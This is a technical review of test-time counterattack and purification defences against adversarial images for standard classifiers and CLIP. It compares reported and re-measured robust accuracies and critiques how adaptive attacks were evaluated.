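p(cat) = eᵗ / (eᵗ + e¹·¹ + e⁰)

The classifier answers "cat" whenever t is above 1.1. The attacker may change t by up to 0.5.

A picture of a cat has t = 1.4, which gives probabilities of 50% for "cat", 37% for "dog" and 12% for "lorry". The attacker lowers t to 0.9, and the probabilities become 38%, 46% and 15%. The anti-adversary layer receives only the attacked picture, so it uses the label "dog". The loss for "dog" rises with t at a rate equal to p(cat), here 0.38, so the layer lowers t further. After a move of 0.5, t is 0.4 and the probability of the wrong label, "dog", has risen from 46% to 55%.

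The same toy classifier shows why attackers who rely on scores have trouble with the layer. If an attacker lowers t from 1.4 to 1.2, the undefended classifier's confidence in "cat" falls from 50.3% to 45.3%, so the attacker can see that the change helped. Suppose the layer can move t by 5, ten times the attacker's budget, which is roughly the real layer's ratio. The classifier still labels both pictures "cat", so the layer raises t to 6.4 and 6.2, and confidence falls only from 99.3% to 99.2%. With slightly larger scores, rounding would erase the difference. The label still changes at t = 1.1, as it did without the layer.

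### Why the decision boundary stays in place

Croce and colleagues' main objection is that strengthening a classifier's current prediction doesn't change that prediction, so the protected system has the same decision boundary as the classifier. They conclude that any measured gain must come from obfuscation, because high confidence almost everywhere flattens the loss that attackers try to maximize.

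The layer can still change a label. When confidence in the top class is below 50%, another class can overtake it even while that confidence rises, and a long step can also overshoot. Croce and colleagues rarely saw the label change, and never after they shortened the layer's steps. Clean accuracy was identical to two decimal places with and without the layer for three of the five CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the largest drop, on a CIFAR-100 classifier, was about one point. Because the layer rarely changes labels, it preserves clean accuracy but adds no robustness.

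Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that an image that fools the classifier also fools the classifier with their layer, so an attacker can ignore the layer. For AWP, the protected system's true robust accuracy can therefore hardly exceed 60.53%. When AutoAttack targeted the whole system, accuracy was 79.21%. The attack did less damage than it would have done by ignoring the defence, which is a strong sign of obfuscated gradients.

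They reply that full knowledge is the least realistic setting, because online services hide their models, and that the layer reduces neither clean accuracy nor worst-case robustness. They argue that if two systems are equally robust in the worst case, the one that better resists black-box attacks is preferable. This argument is reasonable only for attacks that use the layer's scores. Some query attacks use only the final label, and these face the same problem with or without the layer. The paper's own tests of such attacks are weak evidence, because they used 100 images and left accuracy at 85 or 86%, close to the clean level. With one of the two attacks, the layer's "notable improvement" was a single image.

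Alfarra and colleagues also prove that their layer increases the number of steps an attack needs. For a gradient attack with step size α, the increase is a factor of

G = (2 − α) / ((2 − αc) · c)

where 1 − c is the defender's step size as a share of the attacker's. With α = 1 and a defender's step half as long, G is about 1.33. If the defender's step is at least as long, the theorem says the attack never succeeds. This conflicts with their own statement that attacks on the classifier carry over. The proof adds the counter-perturbation to the attacker's image after every step, as though the defender could undo the attacker's saved work. In reality the attacker keeps the image without the counter-perturbation, and the layer starts afresh with every query.

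### Raising the loss for every class

Hedge defence doesn't commit to the predicted label. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, search near the incoming image x′ for the image x″ with the largest total loss over all C classes:

maximise L(f(x″), 1) + L(f(x″), 2) + … + L(f(x″), C), subject to ‖x″ − x′‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The search starts from a random point in this range and takes 20 PGD steps of 4/255. It attacks every class at once, but the losses can't all rise freely because the probabilities must add up to 1. With cross-entropy, the total loss grows as the prediction moves away from equal probabilities for all classes. Its derivative with respect to the score of class k is C · pₖ − 1, so the search tends to raise the scores of classes with above-average probability and lower the rest.

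In the toy classifier, the attacked cat at t = 0.9 has p(cat) = 0.38. Raising t lowers the loss for "cat" at a rate of 0.62 and raises the losses for "dog" and "lorry" at a rate of 0.38 each. The sum of the three losses therefore rises at a rate of 0.76 − 0.62 = 0.14, so hedge defence increases t. Increasing t by 0.5 returns it to 1.4 and restores the label "cat".

The correction that helps with attacked cats can cause errors on attacked dogs. Its direction depends on whether p(cat) is above one third, which happens at t ≈ 0.69. Ignoring the random start, hedge defence therefore moves the boundary between "dog" and "cat" from 1.1 to 0.69. For example, an attacker can move a picture of a dog from t = 0.5 to 1.0, which the classifier alone still labels "dog". Hedge defence then raises t to 1.5, and the answer becomes "cat".

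Wu and colleagues expect a counter-perturbation to gain more accuracy than it loses on adversarially trained classifiers. They argue that adversarial training makes the true class's loss change slowly around the image, while false classes are easier to displace. To test this, they attacked images twice. PGD fooled one classifier on 2,908 test images. A second attack changed 2,889 of those wrong predictions, returning 1,928 to the correct label. It changed only 2,551 of the 5,584 predictions that had withstood the first attack. Wrong predictions were clearly easier to change, at least when the attacker had not tried to stabilise them.

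Their theoretical example is less convincing. The true boundary between its two classes is at 0, but the learned boundary has shifted slightly right, to ζ. Attacked examples between 0 and ζ get the wrong label, and the defence pushes them right, over the learned boundary. This works because the slopes of the two scores change at 0, so the model already contains the information needed to correct its mistake. The example also sums raw scores instead of cross-entropy losses. With cross-entropy and two classes, the total is −log p − log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5. Increasing it always pushes an image away from the learned boundary, so the wrong label stays, as it does with the anti-adversary layer.

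Against oblivious attacks, hedge defence raised the best classifier's accuracy from 66.16% to 72.66% under AutoAttack and from 71.76% to 83.30% under Square Attack. When Wu and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all nine of their attacks, the gain was much smaller, from 66.15% to 68.61%. On an ordinary classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.25%.

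Part of the improvement needs no optimisation. Random noise alone raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy under FAB from 0.04% to 84.37%, because FAB stops at the decision boundary. Accuracy with noise stayed at zero under PGD, which continues past the boundary.

### Restoring agreement between copies of an image

Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, start from the observation that attacks on a classifier also disturb properties of the image that have nothing to do with its label. One such property is that differently cropped and recoloured copies of a picture should look alike to a network, while copies of other pictures should look different. A contrastive loss measures this:

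L_s = −log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ], averaged over pairs i, j from the same image

Here z is a copy's feature vector, cos is cosine similarity, and τ is 0.2. A small two-layer network, trained on clean images, computes z from the classifier's late features. The sum covers copies of the same image and of other images.

Suppose two copies of a clean picture have a similarity of 0.9, and one of them has similarities of 0.1 and −0.2 with copies of two other pictures. The loss is about 0.02. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss rises to 0.41. The defence looks for a counter-perturbation r that brings it down again:

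minimise L_s(x + r) over r, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ 16/255

It takes 40 gradient steps from a random start. No label is involved, and the allowed change is twice the attacker's budget.

Mao and colleagues tested the method on six adversarially trained classifiers. On the classifier with the best results under AutoAttack, the defence raised accuracy from 60.22% to 67.79%. Accuracy with the defence was lower under the Carlini–Wagner attack, at 63.83%, compared with 60.90% without it. According to a theorem in the paper, restoring the disturbed structure raises an upper bound on accuracy, but this does not guarantee higher accuracy.

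They also considered an attacker who knows about the defence. This attacker maximises

L(f(z), y) − λ · L_s(z)

so as to fool the classifier while keeping the contrastive loss low and leaving the defence nothing to repair. As λ grew, the defence helped less, but the attack on the classifier also grew weaker. The attacker did best with λ = 0, which amounts to ignoring the defence. Mao and colleagues call this a "lose-lose situation" for the attacker.

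The conclusion depends on a narrow view of what an attacker can do. Keeping L_s low is one way to get past the defence, because the defence then leaves the image alone, but an attack also succeeds if the defence changes the image and the classifier still mislabels it. The λ experiment doesn't include a more direct attack that runs the defence at every step and uses the classifier's loss on the defended image to update the input.

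### Nine defences under attack

Croce and colleagues re-evaluated these three methods and six others that optimise or iterate at test time. Their attacker knows the defence and all network weights, but not the random numbers a defence will draw. The table lists the accuracy reported in each original paper, the re-evaluated accuracy, and the accuracy of the static model. The last column shows how much longer classification takes with the defence.

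| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Hedge defence | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive reversal | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| SODEF (layer based on a differential equation) | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| AID-Purifier (lowers a detector's suspicion) | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
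| ATLD+ (one step against a trained discriminator) | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| SOAP (makes predictions on altered copies agree) | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Closed-loop control (corrects layer outputs), 2/255 | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| ADP (denoises with a generative model) | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The 34.5% for closed-loop control comes from a reproduction by Croce and colleagues; the original claim was 50%.

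In the first five rows, where the static model was already adversarially trained, no defence improved on it, and four of the five scored lower. The evidence that the defences don't help is stronger than the evidence that they do harm. Hedge defence's two-point loss is 20 images out of 1,000, and its accuracy on two other classifiers, 59.2% and 45.2%, was practically the same as without the defence. ADP added 33.7 points to an ordinary classifier, but adversarial training achieves far more without the extra running time.

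### The attacks that worked

Croce and colleagues tested the anti-adversary layer with RayS, a query attack that uses only the predicted label, without gradients or scores. After up to 10,000 queries per image, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer, which directly counters the claim about black-box robustness. The 66.6% still overestimates robust accuracy. Adversarial images computed on AWP alone, using PGD with an automatic step size, lowered accuracy to 63.7% for both systems, and AWP's accuracy under the full AutoAttack is lower still, at 60.53%.

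Hedge defence took more work to attack because it has a random start and its steps use only the sign of the gradient, which blocks ordinary differentiation. Wu and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack with BPDA, which reduced accuracy on one classifier only from 66.38% to 65.78%. The static model scored 63.17% under PGD, so the defence seemed to keep most of its gain. But they used plain PGD and did not average over the random start. They also argued that a thorough evaluation should leave the defence out when computing the attack, since including it made their attacks weaker, but an attacker who got poor results from one method would try another.

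Croce and colleagues changed several things at once:

- They shortened the defence from 20 steps to five while computing the attack, which makes BPDA's approximation more accurate.
- They averaged gradients over four random starts (EOT).
- They replaced cross-entropy with AutoAttack's ratio of score differences, aimed at five wrong classes in turn.
- They tested the finished images on the full 20-step defence.

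Accuracy on the classifier in the table fell to 61.1%, or 61.0% when images computed on the static model were also counted. On the classifier Wu and colleagues used for their own adaptive attack, accuracy fell to 59.2%, the same as the static model's.

The attack on contrastive reversal used BPDA with 16 random draws per step and reduced accuracy to 58.4%, compared with 63.9% for adversarial images computed on the static model. Fixing the random numbers lowered accuracy further, to 56.4%, so randomness accounted for some of the remaining robustness.

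This test has two weaknesses. To fit the defence on one graphics card, Croce and colleagues processed images in batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have weakened it. The released code also takes its comparison images from the same batch, so the attacker could alter those too. Croce and colleagues built another version with separate comparison images that the attacker couldn't alter. In that version, the defence didn't improve on the static model even against attacks designed without regard to it, so the attacker's access to the comparison images probably doesn't explain the poor result.

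Variations on the same techniques broke the remaining defences. SOAP purifies an image through a series of intermediate images, and averaging the classifier's gradients over all of them reduced accuracy to 3.7%. ADP was originally evaluated with BPDA, although gradients through its networks were available. Using those gradients with 200 random draws per step halved its accuracy. The closed-loop control paper had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradients were too hard to calculate, but a rough approximation of them was enough to break the defence.

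### Why AutoAttack's saved images mislead

Several of the original evaluations ran AutoAttack on the static model, saved the images and passed them through the defence. For contrastive reversal, this made AutoAttack look weaker than plain PGD (67.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, 64.64% under PGD).

AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged when its attack fails or when the classifier already gets the image wrong. The classifier in this example labels about 89.7% of clean images correctly and 60.2% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack alters only about 29% of the test images, and the defence receives the other 71% clean. A defence that leaves clean images alone keeps nearly all of the 60.2%, and every attacked image that it happens to repair adds to the score.

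For the dog at t = 0.5, AutoAttack would fail on the toy classifier, since t can reach only 1.0, and would return the clean picture, which Hedge defence labels correctly. The failed attempt at t = 1.0 would have fooled Hedge defence, but the evaluator never tests it. AutoAttack also does not need to continue once a label has changed, so even its successful images may lie close to the boundary, where a small disturbance can restore the correct label.

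Croce and colleagues repeated the test with images that maximise the loss whether or not the label changes. The difference was considerable:

| Defence | AutoAttack's saved images | Images with the highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive reversal | 67.0% | 63.9% |
| Hedge defence | 69.2% | 65.9% |
| SODEF | 60.9% | 52.2% |

This correction alone brought SODEF's accuracy below the static model's 53.9%. The same flaw matters less for purifiers such as DISCO that protect an ordinary classifier, because AutoAttack succeeds on nearly every image against such a classifier.

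### Recommendations for evaluators

The most effective attack differed from one defence to the next, so Croce and colleagues offer no standard test. They recommend these steps:

- Compute attacks on the static model and on other models, and pass on the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.
- Check with query attacks, including one that uses only labels, that the defence is more robust than the static model.
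- Run a strong gradient attack, with several losses and restarts, on the whole system.
- If gradients vanish or don't exist, use BPDA and try several approximations, including gradients from intermediate images.
- Average over random choices, or fix them at each step of the attack.
- Design an attack for the particular defence, and expect it to do more damage than an attack that ignores the defence.

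When a paper's adaptive attack is weaker than its oblivious one, as with contrastive reversal, the adaptive attack has failed and provides little evidence about the defence. Croce and colleagues also want researchers to weigh any gain against the added computation. They don't reject test-time optimisation in principle, and suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if it forced attackers to use even more.

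### ZeroPur, a later method

*ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses blurring to choose the direction of the counter-perturbation. Blurring an attacked image tends to move its features back towards those of the clean image, but it also destroys detail, so ZeroPur uses the blurred copy as a guide instead of classifying it. It first takes ten gradient steps that make the classifier's features for the image more similar to its features for the blurred copy. It then returns to the original input and takes 50 steps that move the features as far as possible in the direction they moved during the first ten, with a penalty for straying too far. The total change to a colour value is at most 10/255, and the method needs no training.

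An ordinary ResNet-18 with ZeroPur scored 69.62% under AutoAttack, with 92.56% clean accuracy. The test was oblivious and used a reduced AutoAttack, with two gradient attacks and no Square Attack. Even a simple defence can do well on such a test. On ImageNet, blurring each picture gave an ordinary ResNet-50 an accuracy of 60.35% at 4/255, while the best adversarially trained model in the comparison reached 40.60%. ZeroPur reached 67.09%, so its 60 optimisation steps added less than seven points to a plain blur.

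Accuracy was much lower under the adaptive attack BPDA, at about 40% with the ResNet-18 and 34% with a WideResNet-28-10, both trained in the usual way. For comparison, the adversarially trained WideResNets in the same paper scored between 60.73% and 63.89% under AutoAttack. When Liu and colleagues trained the classifiers on heavily altered pictures, for example with changed colours, ZeroPur's accuracy under BPDA rose to about 70%. They attribute this gain to greater tolerance of blurred inputs.

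That 70% figure needs a stronger test. ZeroPur starts from random noise, but the paper does not mention averaging over that noise. The attack also uses the simplest form of BPDA across all 60 steps, and Croce and colleagues had to refine that form for other defences. The paper includes no label-only attack. Its second adaptive test follows the λ experiment of Mao and colleagues. In both, attackers do best by ignoring the defence, although the BPDA attack in the ZeroPur paper does far more damage. Liu and colleagues concede in their conclusion that ZeroPur remains less effective against strong adaptive attacks.

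Old scores also still appear in newer comparisons. A version of the ZeroPur paper that cites work from 2025 lists contrastive reversal at 58.20% and 67.15% under AutoAttack. These are the original figures for two classifiers from the test with saved images. Its ImageNet table lists the method at 31.32% under AutoAttack, but Mao and colleagues reported that number for PGD with 20 steps.

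## Counterattacks for image-and-text models

Hedge defence computes its counter-perturbation from a classifier's scores for a fixed set of classes. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, has no fixed set because users supply the class names. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) proposes a test-time counterattack (TTC) that needs no labels, class names or training. TTC alters the image to change CLIP's internal representation of it as much as possible. At a budget of 4/255, it raises accuracy from almost zero to about 21% if the attacker does not account for it, but to only about 1% in the strongest published test by an attacker who does.

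### How CLIP labels a picture

CLIP consists of an image encoder f and a text encoder g, trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and training makes the embeddings of matching images and texts similar. To classify a picture, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP compares the picture x with each text tᵢ by cosine similarity and picks the most similar one:

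sᵢ = f(x) · g(tᵢ) / ( ‖f(x)‖ ‖g(tᵢ)‖ )

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

The temperature T is typically 0.01. This is called zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no training examples for the classes in question.

Suppose a picture has similarities of 0.30 with "cat", 0.25 with "dog" and 0.20 with "lorry". CLIP's low temperature magnifies these small gaps, so the probability of "cat" is 99.3%. If an attacker lowers the similarity with "cat" by 0.03 and raises the similarity with "dog" by 0.03, CLIP classifies the picture as "dog" with a probability of 73%.

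Adversarial training also works on CLIP, but it requires computing new attacks throughout training and damages the broad knowledge that makes CLIP useful. Xing and colleagues retrained CLIP on the Tiny ImageNet dataset with TeCoA, an adversarial training method. Clean accuracy on that dataset rose from 57.64% to 70.86%, but the average over 16 other datasets fell from 61.51% to 40.25%. Average robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 2.70% to 26.54%.

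### The counterattack

TTC leaves CLIP's parameters alone. It takes the incoming image x, attacked or not, and solves

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255

Xing and colleagues took this objective from an existing attack on CLIP that works without labels. The defender therefore attacks the image a second time, hoping to move it away from where the first attack put it.

They based this on an observation about random noise. Let n be a small amount of noise and let τ be the relative change it causes in the embedding:

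τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Attacked images had a lower τ than clean ones under weak noise, but their τ rose disproportionately under strong noise. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability" and describe the attacked image as trapped in a small region of the embedding space. Wu and colleagues had described the opposite for hedge defence, where attacked images were more sensitive to small noise than clean ones.

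The theoretical explanation for false stability is weak, though the measurements don't depend on it. The explanation is that PGD leads to a point where the encoder responds very strongly in one direction, and random noise hardly moves the image in that direction. But for small noise, the average squared change in the embedding is proportional to the sum of the squared entries in the encoder's matrix of derivatives. A strong response in one direction increases that sum, so by itself it would make attacked images less stable.

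TTC uses false stability to decide which images to counterattack:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measure τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with only this noise added.
3. Otherwise, start from the noise and take N gradient steps that increase the distance from the original embedding.
4. Average the perturbations from all stages, giving stage j a weight proportional to exp(2j), and classify the image with this average added.

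With two steps, the weights are about 2% for the initial noise, 12% for the first step and 87% for the second. Xing and colleagues used two steps against attacks of 1/255 and five against attacks of 4/255. They recommend at most three steps when the attacker's budget is unknown, as it would be for a real defender.

### How well the threshold protects clean images

On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 85.12% without a defence and 81.18% with either random noise alone or TTC. The threshold in step 2 therefore seems to stop nearly every counterattack on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the loss of about four points comes from the noise.

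The rule works much worse on ImageNet, where clean accuracy falls from 59.34% with noise alone to 49.39% with two steps of TTC and 34.00% with five. Many clean ImageNet images must therefore fall below the threshold.

The threshold also lets some attacked images through. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 increased average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 39.17% to 44.52%, but lowered clean accuracy from 59.75% to 47.75%.

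### Whether the old decision boundary carries over

Croce and colleagues objected that the anti-adversary layer keeps the classifier's decision boundary. TTC's counterattack doesn't use the predicted label and can easily move an image across that boundary, so the objection applies only to images that pass the threshold and aren't counterattacked. These keep CLIP's label unless the noise changes it.

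However, changing the label does not always correct it. Suppose embeddings lie on a circle, with "cat" at 0°, "dog" at 60° and the boundary halfway between them. An attacked cat is at 35°. Moving it by 25° takes it either to 10°, where CLIP answers "cat", or to 60°, where CLIP answers "dog". TTC's objective has the same value at both points because they are equally far from 35°, so it does not favour the correct one. Su and Balogh (2025) make the same criticism in *ATAC*.

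TTC still restores many labels, possibly because the attack had already moved the image about as far as it could in a direction in which the embedding changes quickly. Moving the image back would then be the easiest way to change the embedding again. If so, TTC depends on the attacker having used an ordinary attack on undefended CLIP.

### Scores against attackers who ignore the counterattack

Xing and colleagues tested 16 datasets with ten-step PGD, computed on CLIP alone. These are the averages:

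| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 1/255 | Robust accuracy, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| Random noise | 61.61% | 3.86% | 0.06% |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.35% | 12.01% | 0.53% |
| Hedge defence | 56.62% | 13.81% | 1.19% |
| Nine crops and flips, combined | 61.79% | 33.28% | 7.79% |
| TTC | 59.75% (two steps), 55.99% (five) | 39.17% | 20.63% |

At 1/255, combining nine crops and flips of the image comes within six points of TTC. It needs no optimisation and doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but its results varied considerably between runs. TTC's lead is larger at 4/255, where its average includes 47.39% on PCAM, a two-class set of medical images on which undefended CLIP scores only 52% without an attack. TTC averages 18.85% on the other 15 datasets.

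The comparison of TTC's 39.17% with TeCoA's 26.54% also unfairly favours TTC, because the attacker computed gradients through the retrained TeCoA model but not through TTC. DISCO's comparison with RobustBench had the same flaw.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), an outside team, roughly confirmed the oblivious result in *ReACT-CLIP*. They measured 23.31% for TTC at 4/255 on 12 datasets, where the original scores average 21.19%. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, report only 6.8%, but they used a different set of ten datasets and a 100-step PGD attack. They may also have run TTC with too few counterattack steps. They report 51.8% clean accuracy for TTC on ImageNet, which is close to the original figure for two steps and far above the 34.00% for five.

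The ranking of the older methods is less certain. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tested them on a more accurate version of CLIP. On CIFAR-10, the anti-adversary layer kept 78.5% and TTC kept 18.4%. On ImageNet, the layer was slightly ahead, at 37.1% against 35.8%. Xing and colleagues limited the layer's changes to 4/255, whereas the original layer has no such limit, which may explain part of the difference. A method that strengthens the predicted label should not be able to correct this many wrong labels. Perhaps large changes of almost any kind disrupt an attack tuned to undefended CLIP.

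### Counterattacks with more directions or more views

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diversifying Counterattacks* that TTC searches too narrowly. Their version, DOC, uses momentum and adds a random component at right angles to the gradient to each gradient step. It also measures sensitivity to noise over several noisy copies instead of one, and scales the counterattack gradually instead of switching it on or off. On 16 datasets at 4/255, DOC had 31.02% robust accuracy and 58.26% clean accuracy, compared with 21.22% and 55.63% for TTC. The random component accounts for most of the gain in robustness, and the new sensitivity measure for the gain in clean accuracy.

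The paper's description of that measure contradicts its formula. According to the text, a low score suggests a clean image, but the formula makes the counterattack strongest when the score is low. The formula matches Xing and colleagues' rule, so the mistake is probably in the text.

Kim and Um found that sensitivity to noise does not reliably indicate how strongly an image has been attacked. On a set of sketches, for example, it rose when the attack budget increased from 1/255 to 4/255, then fell at 8/255. Their method, MAC, makes a second copy of the image with a slight rotation, shift and rescaling, and sometimes blur, noise or changed colours. It counterattacks both copies and averages their similarities with each text. The strength of each counterattack depends on how much the embedding changes when MAC alters that copy again.

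Under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255, MAC kept 45.2% accuracy. Without the rotations, shifts and rescaling, it kept 6.0%, less than TTC. Much of MAC's robustness to attackers unaware of the defence therefore depends on these transformations, which disrupt attacks tuned to exact pixel positions.

### Correcting the embedding instead of the picture

Other successors leave the pixels alone and correct CLIP's embedding of the image. AOM adds strong noise to several copies, averages their embeddings and moves the original embedding slightly past that average. ReACT-CLIP, the method of Malik and colleagues, does the same but chooses the amount of noise for each image, and skips images that appear clean. Malik and colleagues compared these methods on 12 datasets, again with attacks on undefended CLIP:

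| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 62.57% | 32.35% | 23.31% | 5.52% |
| DOC | 62.87% | 43.65% | 32.44% | 2.08% |
| MAC | 66.14% | 23.72% | 33.29% | 8.75% |
| AOM | 50.60% | 55.86% | 49.62% | 13.33% |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.38% | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.83% |

AOM needs no optimisation and is more accurate than all three counterattacks on attacked images, but it loses much more accuracy on clean images. MAC and ReACT-CLIP are more accurate against attacks of size 4/255 than 1/255, which cannot reflect their true robustness, because an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels can also change it by only 1. MAC's true accuracy at 4/255 is therefore at most 23.72%. Malik and colleagues explain that weak attacks are harder to tell from clean images, so ReACT-CLIP leaves some of them uncorrected.

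Su and Balogh's ATAC is the most extreme case. It compares the image's embedding with those of five flipped or rotated copies. If the differences all point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and shifts its embedding a long way along their average. On six datasets, at an attack strength of 4/255, it labelled 81.36% of attacked images correctly, but only 58.06% of clean ones.

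Su and Balogh suspected that PGD reveals the true label, because it pushes the embedding directly away from the right class. To test this, they first raised the attack's budget to a very large 127.5/255, and ATAC's accuracy rose to 88.74%. When they instead directed PGD towards a chosen wrong class, accuracy fell to 35.44%, although neither attack uses any knowledge of ATAC. They conclude that ATAC exploits a flaw in the standard attack but doesn't depend on it entirely. ATAC's headline score is also a poor measure of its security, since a routine variant of PGD more than halves that score.

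### When the attacker knows about the counterattack

Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not what the user does with the image afterwards. This assumption is now standard for such defences. Malik and colleagues also make it, and *Beyond False Stability* (2026) defends it as realistic because anyone can download CLIP while the defence stays on the user's side, which is the same argument made earlier for oblivious attacks.

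The TTC paper's appendix describes an adaptive attack. It replaces the counterattack with a single gradient step, which makes the whole system differentiable, and then runs PGD through it. Xing and colleagues give no accuracy for this attack.

Su and Balogh supplied the missing test, with two strategies. "Lure" keeps τ low so that TTC counterattacks, and maximises the classification loss after the counterattack. "Avoid" fools undefended CLIP while raising τ, so that the image passes as clean. They attacked ATAC with corresponding strategies. The table shows average accuracy on six datasets at 4/255:

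| Attack | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP alone | 16.46% | 76.67% |
| Avoid | 2.78% | 24.25% |
| Lure | 1.28% | 7.21% |

These are the averages the paper reports. Some differ slightly from the averages of its scores for the individual datasets, which are 1.11% rather than 1.28% for TTC under Lure and 79.67% rather than 76.67% for ATAC under PGD.

The result for TTC comes from a rival team. Its scores are all multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each dataset had only about 240 images. The listed settings also give TTC a counterattack budget of 2/255, half the usual amount, which may have weakened the defence. But both attacks ran for only ten steps, and a longer attack would probably lower TTC's scores further. It would probably also lower ATAC's 7.21%, which Su and Balogh call "nontrivial robustness".

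In its inventors' test on ten datasets at 4/255, MAC kept 17.5% accuracy under an attack aimed at it. That is more than TTC or ATAC kept under Lure, the more damaging of the two attacks on each, but less than ATAC's 24.25% under Avoid. Kim and Um ran the full defence in the forward pass but used BPDA to replace it with the identity when computing gradients. This ignores the movement of the second copy, so that copy's gradients are assigned to the wrong pixels. Tests using BPDA had already greatly overstated the robustness of IRAD, which also moves pixels, so MAC's 17.5% is probably too high.

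Kim and Um also tested TTC on the images from this attack, and it labelled 2.4% correctly. They count this in MAC's favour, but the attack wasn't designed for TTC, so the two defences weren't tested against equally well-targeted attacks.

Another of their tests suggests that an attacker needs to know little about MAC to weaken it. DI²-FGSM randomly resizes the picture while computing the attack, so that the result depends less on exact pixel positions. Without using MAC at all, it cut MAC's accuracy from 45.2% to 21.3%, nearly as low as the attack built specifically for MAC brought it.
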